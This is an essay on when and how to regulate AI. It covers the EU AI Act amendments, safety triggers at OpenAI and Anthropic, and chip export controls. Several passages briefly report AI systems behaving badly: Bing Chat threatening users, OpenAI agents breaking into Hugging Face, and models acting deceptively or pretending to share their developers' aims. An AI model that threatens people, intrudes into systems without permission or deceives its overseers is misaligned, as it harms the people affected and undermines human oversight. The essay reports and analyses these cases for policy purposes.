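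The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that the late standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also says that requiring every company to make sure its staff understood AI did not suit all companies and weighed particularly on smaller ones, so companies now only have to take steps to support such learning. According to the law, the definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that it could have put strict conditions on systems that posed little danger.

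The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the amendments avoid the real problem, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU "only bought (itself) more time" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The delay may also make later deadlines less credible. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money before they knew the standards, while those that did nothing got another 16 months, so more companies will probably do nothing next time.

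The EU's high-risk AI rules addressed harms that were already familiar in 2021, such as discrimination in hiring. They were early only in that legislators fixed the deadlines before anyone had written the standards. The general-purpose chapter has had fewer delays because companies can follow a code of practice instead of standards. But only formal standards would give them a legal presumption that they comply, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

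The general-purpose chapter could still fail for lack of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's finding that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look too small for the work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### A ban that came after the harm

The EU's 2024 AI Act didn't ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The EU added a ban after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe. By then such apps had spread widely. The amending law describes the images they make as sexual violence, above all against women.

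The EU could act fairly quickly here because the Act already listed forbidden practices and required the Commission to keep that list under review, so legislators only had to add to it. The ban still came too late for people whose pictures were already circulating.

The ban also came after developers had built their products. It covers general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can add filters, but one that has published the weights can fix only the next version. Developers could have dealt with the problem more cheaply and completely by cleaning the training data at the start.

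### What history shows about delay

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for evidence about timing in the history of other technologies, including the internet. Its early designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers had been warning about computer security for years. A 1976 article counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day.

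The government prosecuted Morris but left most of the weaknesses in place. By 2002 companies, internet providers and governments relied on the existing design, and the chance to secure its foundations had passed. Nobody seems sure how much this cost. Bommasani and colleagues put the damage at millions of dollars a year, but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

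Tobacco companies worked to discredit evidence that smoking was harmful. A 1954 study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The companies' own research confirmed the danger, yet they paid for public statements stressing how uncertain it was. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and weak federal regulation then overrode stricter state efforts. A 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. Exxon's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

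The main lesson from tobacco and oil is that a government waiting for proof learns little if the people who have it are paid to keep it quiet. That is a good reason to make AI companies disclose their test results, whatever one thinks about stricter rules. Bommasani and colleagues add that they don't assume AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

Bommasani and colleagues also include cases that turned out well, such as seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them, but belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars unaffordable or less useful. They admit that AI is harder, because it crosses borders and leaves society much less time to argue.

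The people who chose all these cases knew how they ended. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. That is a sensible way to study how delay does harm, but it leaves out warnings that came to nothing and rules that did more harm than good. A report built around those omitted cases would make waiting look wise. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, for instance, limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and made someone walk in front with a red flag. Parliament kept very low speed limits until 1896.

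In the terms of the worked example, the California cases are evidence about how fast a window closes when the danger is real, which a government badly needs to know. But we cannot use them to estimate p, the probability that a danger is real, or C, the cost of a mistaken rule. To estimate those, someone would have to list the warnings that experts gave in, say, 1970 and find out what became of each one.

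People who read the draft report in March 2025 drew opposite conclusions from it. Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose group had sponsored bills to protect voters from AI, told CalMatters that the report's main advice to the state was to wait and see. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, which had supported SB 1047, welcomed the report's warning that the time to regulate might be running out.

### Amodei's case for rules in stages

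Amodei thinks restraint was right a few years ago and would be wrong now. In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might someday help people make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form these risks would take or how to test for them. So he favoured laws like SB 53, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could use that information to write more precise rules once the risks were clearer. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

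By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI like aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers. He expects that AI may one day need controls more like those on nuclear material, but thinks it would be a mistake to write them now.

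In some ways this is stricter than SB 1047, which left testing to the developers and relied on auditors and lawsuits to hold them accountable. Like SB 1047, it uses a compute threshold, the feature Newsom disliked most. Two years of evidence seem to have changed Amodei's view of how much regulation AI needs more than his view of how to decide which models to regulate.

Amodei's account makes sense of the past but is less reassuring about the future. He worries that policymakers' recent actions are at least a year behind the technology, which is a long time at the pace METR measures. If legislators begin each stage only when the evidence for it is plain, and then take two years to implement it, every stage will take effect two years late. He proposes preparing in advance so that governments can respond faster next time, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

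Transparency laws also may not have produced the evidence that he says changed the situation. His main example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced voluntarily in April 2026, only about three months after SB 53 took effect.

The argument for starting with disclosure also depends on how hard it is to fix a bad law. The EU amended the AI Act just over eight months after the Commission proposed the changes, adding a new ban and postponing other rules. If California could have moved that fast, it could have passed SB 1047 in 2024 and corrected the compute threshold in 2025. But the EU's amendments mostly gave companies more time, and a legislature might find it harder to agree on changes that cost companies money.

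### Rules for abilities that do not exist yet

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that safety advocates had moved too soon. After ChatGPT appeared, they had pushed for laws against abilities that AI didn't have yet. He accepted that the risks were real, but objected that such laws impose burdens immediately while any benefits come years later, so they are bound to be unpopular.

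Leicht thought early pushes for binding rules also damaged later efforts. Advocates had warned of AI-made pathogens to make the danger vivid, and lost credibility when tests suggested that the current risk was small. SB 1047 had left an organised opposition ready for the next bill. Leicht would rather have spent that time building expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, and fought for binding rules once the dangers were easier to see. He granted that this would be a poor plan if AI advanced in sudden jumps, with no large warning first.

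The events of 2026 partly support his view of the politics. Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face persuaded more legislators than years of forecasts had. Neither was a catastrophe, so these warnings came in time to be of some use. The UK's AISI has supplied some of the best evidence about the newest models. But the opposition has been less effective than he feared. SB 53 became law within a year of the veto, and Newsom signed at least three more AI bills in September 2026.

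Leicht's timing looks worse. The abilities he said did not exist yet included helping with large-scale cyberattacks and escaping human control. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 16 months after he wrote, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months after that. If a law takes two years from first draft to enforcement, legislators preparing for Mythos Preview would have had to start in the spring of 2024, when SB 1047 was before the California legislature.

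The EU's chapter on general-purpose models is also evidence against always waiting for an AI ability to appear before making laws about it. Legislators decided to cover cyberattacks and loss of control when both were still mostly forecasts. The duties already applied at the time of the July break-in, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, so it is too early to say how much the duties will prevent. Still, enforcement began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. If European legislators had waited for the break-in and then taken just as long, enforcement would have begun in March 2030.

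Leicht's objection is most persuasive against laws that prescribe a particular remedy or measurement for an ability nobody has seen. A law that requires companies to look for a named danger can come much earlier, because legislators don't need to know in advance what the companies will find.

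## Early steps that keep later choices open

Governments have options between a full commitment and doing nothing. Congress could give a chip ban an expiry date, so that a mistaken ban would do less harm, or hire inspectors now, so that a later ban would be more likely to work. It could also require AI companies to look for a danger before it decides whether to limit what they build.

In the worked example, acting now was worth 16, from a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of losing 20. Suppose the government could avoid three quarters of that loss, for instance by repealing a mistaken rule before companies had spent most of the money needed to comply. The loss would then be 5, and acting now would be worth 26.5. Waiting would be better only if the chance of the window staying open were above 88%, rather than above 53% as before.

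Preparation makes waiting more valuable. Waiting was worth 12 when the window had a 40% chance of staying open in the dangerous world. If a preparatory step raised that chance to 80%, waiting would be worth 24, minus the cost of the step. Preparing and then waiting would therefore be better than acting now if the step cost less than 8.

| Choice | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to recover the cost of a mistake | 16 |
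| Act now, with three quarters of that cost recoverable | 26.5 |
| Wait without preparing | 12 |
| Prepare, then wait | 24 minus the cost of preparing |

An official who compared preparation only with waiting unprepared would pay up to 12 for it, but if it costs more than 8, the government would do better to act now. If most of the cost of a mistake is recoverable, acting now is better even when preparation is free.

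### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that people who want more evidence before regulating AI should want some regulation immediately. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Process rules produce missing knowledge about AI, so knowing too little is a reason to adopt them quickly. It can also be a good reason to delay a ban, though not always a decisive one.

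Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, including those they never planned to release. They would have to get independent risk assessments, report serious incidents, and document how much compute they use and where it is. They would also have to state whether they had a procedure for shutting a system down. SB 1047 would have imposed a substantive rule instead, requiring developers to be able to shut a system down.

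Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 objectives in February 2025, and the United States fully met one, by having an AI safety institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. California's SB 53 has since met several of the objectives within the state.

Companies have little reason to produce this evidence unprompted. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to keep such records and letting courts compare them with those of competitors, so that a developer would gain less by not looking for dangers.

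They answer the complaint that the rules would be too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That is less reassuring for small companies, but a threshold based on compute or spending would exempt most of them. Newsom was right that compute is a poor guide to danger, but when a process rule covers the wrong company, the usual result is extra paperwork.

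The other objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This is a good answer if officials read the evidence fairly, but a developer might still worry that they would overreact to one alarming test result.

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy" against it. Casper's group found the article's recommendations too vague to act on. By 2025 Bommasani's group had moved closer to the view of Casper and colleagues, arguing that evidence should shape policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, through testing before release,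 public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups still differ over thresholds. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on compute or cost, while Casper and colleagues think governments may have nothing better until they can evaluate models well themselves.

Process rules help a government learn but do little to preserve its chance to act. When a year of research had an even chance of revealing the truth, waiting was worth 23s, and acting now was better if s was below 0.70. If a disclosure rule raised the chance of learning the truth to 80%, waiting would be worth about 27s, and the threshold would fall to 0.59. But if s were 0.4, waiting would be worth only about 11, less than acting now. If a government needs to restrict chips this year, requiring more reports won't make up for missing the chance.

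### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Lawmakers who can't agree that a danger is real may still agree on what to do if it appears. Companies have tried this with if-then commitments. In the basic form described in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), certain protections must be in place if an AI model has a certain capability. Karnofsky's fuller version adds that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. Some people who want more evidence before acting also support the idea. Bommasani's 2024 article called for a "blueprint" matching possible conditions to policy responses, which Transformer, an AI policy publication, found strikingly similar to if-then commitments.

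Putting a trigger in a statute also means that a government doesn't have to win another vote later. In the earlier example, that would raise the chance that the window for a chip ban is still open after three years from 41% to 51%, just below the 53% at which waiting becomes the better choice. China could still build its own chips before the trigger's condition was met, so Congress would also need stricter equipment controls, which would raise the chance to 73%.

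The trigger also has to leave enough time for the measure to take effect. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for countries to agree to restrictions that would begin when AI systems reach dangerous capabilities. One objection is that countries would race to that point and then might not be able to stop.

When AI progress is fast, it is easy to underestimate how early a slow-acting policy must start. Suppose a government thinks AI will be dangerous once models can do tasks that take a person 3,200 hours, and a chip ban needs 18 months to affect models. At the pace METR reports, task lengths would grow 32-fold in that time, so the ban would have to begin when models can do 100-hour tasks. Many people would then say the danger is still far off.

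### OpenAI's threshold in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reached one of the triggers in its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

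On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, OpenAI was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. In one test, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer itself. OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

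This is fairly good evidence that a trigger can change what a company does. OpenAI began the stricter controls 25 days before it was sure they were necessary. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it covered. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until August 28, though the break-in at Hugging Face was a major reason for those delays.

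The threshold did not help with the break-in, because Astra had no part in it and OpenAI had never designated an earlier model as Critical. A government using the same threshold would have tightened its rules only after the first serious incident. It could reduce this problem by adding a second trigger, based on behaviour, such as any attack a model makes on a system without permission.

OpenAI also controlled the trigger and the decision to proceed. Its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group and can rewrite the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that they rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it was willing to release high-risk models with suitable protections, and to consider releasing a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar.

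OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This time it was adding protections, including more monitoring and earlier checks on alignment. People can't count on a company keeping a trigger the same, though changing a trigger doesn't necessarily weaken it.

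### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The 2023 policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It also implied that Anthropic would stop training and releasing models if it could not put those safeguards in place.

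The policy had some of the effects Anthropic wanted. To meet the policy's third level of safeguards, the company developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it turned them on in May 2025. But when Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of the policy in February 2026, it admitted that the policy's thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected.

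Biology was the clearest case. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

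Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of policy changes that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the longer interval could, because at the pace METR reported in November 2026, the tasks that models can do become 1.8 times as long in three months and 3.2 times as long in six.

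Anthropic changed some requirements just as they were about to matter. On May 14, 2025 it narrowed its third-level security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, and it began applying the third-level safeguards that month. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, which a model meets if it can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

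The higher threshold may be no easier to measure. METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate used a later baseline than the threshold does, but an equally wide range measured from Anthropic's baseline would not show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The new policy also dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

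Karnofsky, who had written the primer on if-then commitments, led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

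Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest change over a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Their view of the company's policy is reasonable, but it is not very reassuring about voluntary triggers. Anthropic's explanation for the change is a good argument for putting triggers into law, where they would also bind its American competitors and a company could not rewrite them.

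A legal trigger would still need some way to handle ambiguous results. One option, suggested by OpenAI's treatment of Astra, is to apply the stronger measure unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. This would sometimes hold back harmless models. Lawmakers could limit that harm, and the incentive to hide results, by starting with a modest measure such as outside testing and requiring a complete stop only when the evidence is stronger.

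Without a written trigger, people may get used to each new danger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises someone might have written in 2020, such as to pause AI development if a system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies have kept developing AI. The essay argues that companies should now act as if they had made the promise. But a trigger written in 2020 might have been a bad one, since models showed some deceptive behaviour in tests long before they could do much harm with it. Lawmakers need a way to correct a trigger without leaving that decision to the companies it restricts.

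### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators vote to keep it. A review date only makes officials reconsider the rule, so it is weaker but less likely to end a useful rule by accident. In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that rules should change as regulators learn, and that regulators should also examine how well their own methods of learning work.

Temporary rules often outlast their original deadlines. Britain's income tax returned in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Parliament still has to renew it every year. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020 after lawmakers failed to agree on a renewal.

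The same can happen to a temporary ban on regulation. The American ban on safety rules for commercial human spaceflight, which ICLE regards as a model for AI, originally ran until 2012. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. A three-year freeze on state AI laws could also last much longer than planned.

In the worked example, an expiry date that made three quarters of a mistake's cost recoverable raised the value of acting now from 16 to 26.5. Suppose there is only an even chance that legislators will let a mistaken rule end. The average cost of a mistake is then 12.5, and acting now is worth about 21. That is still better than acting with no expiry date, but worse than if the rule were certain to end.

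An expiry date can also end a rule that people still need. If such a lapse would lose the rule's whole benefit, a permanent rule is better when the chance of a lapse exceeds 35%, as it might well with a closely divided Congress. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting an agency extend the rule briefly while they debate it.

### Licences and chip locations

Export licences let a government change its policy without passing another law. The United States could stop approving H200 sales to China at any time, but it could not recover chips already delivered. So if Washington wanted Chinese companies to have some access to American chips while it learned more about AI, renting the chips to them would be safer than selling them.

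Companies can't rely on a licence that the government may revoke. Chinese companies that expect to lose access have a reason to keep ordering from Huawei, and American cloud providers may hesitate to build data centres for customers they could lose within months. A licence may also be harder to revoke than it looks, because the companies that profit from it will try to keep it.

Location checks would help the government tell whether a buyer had obeyed the terms of a licence. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. The options include inspecting data centres, having companies attest to a chip's location, and having the chip respond to a signal, or ping (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Attestation is the cheapest option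 but the easiest for a smuggler to fake.

A ping can set a limit on how far a chip is from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers the server within five milliseconds is at most about 500 km away. A slow answer is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network might be congested.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. His statement suggests tracking is technically possible, but doesn't establish what tracking would cost or how well it would resist tampering.

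The United States can decide next year how to respond to missing chips, but only if it requires that the chips it exports this year can report where they are. These location checks would still reveal little about the smuggled chips already in China. They also wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where the seller said they would be.

### Staff, and preparation that replaces action

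A government can hire the trained people it needs for inspections and tests before it decides on a stronger rule. Suppose a chip ban has an 80% chance each year of remaining useful, and full enforcement starts two years after the decision because an agency has to recruit staff. The ban then has a 64% chance of still being useful when full enforcement starts. If hiring early cuts the delay to one year, the chance rises to 80%.

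This kind of preparation costs little compared with most AI policies. If the 160 people that Pour Demain recommended for the EU's AI Office each cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €24 million a year. Keeping them is harder than paying for them. Specialists with too little to do may leave for AI companies that pay several times as much, and their knowledge will soon date if they have no access to new models. An agency could keep its staff busy by having them run the tests and read the reports that process rules require.

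Preparation can also become a substitute for acting. Suppose that in the worked example preparation lowers the expected value by 2 and raises the chance that the window stays open in the dangerous world to 80%. Preparing and waiting is then worth 22 if the government is certain to act once it knows the danger is real. If the chance that it will then act is below 75%, it should have adopted the measure at the start.

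Governments may not always follow through. A new institute or reporting law lets politicians say they have dealt with AI, which can end the pressure for anything stronger. Companies that oppose limits can also support more research as a way to delay those limits.

Some goals eventually require a substantive rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Regulators would need reliable tests and trained staff to enforce such a limit, but these would not be enough unless someone also had the power to stop a model's development.

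Legislators could make delay less likely by setting a date on which a stronger measure takes effect unless an agency finds that it isn't needed. Opponents would then have to win a decision to stop it. But if the preparation isn't finished by that date, legislators will have to postpone the measure, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI systems.
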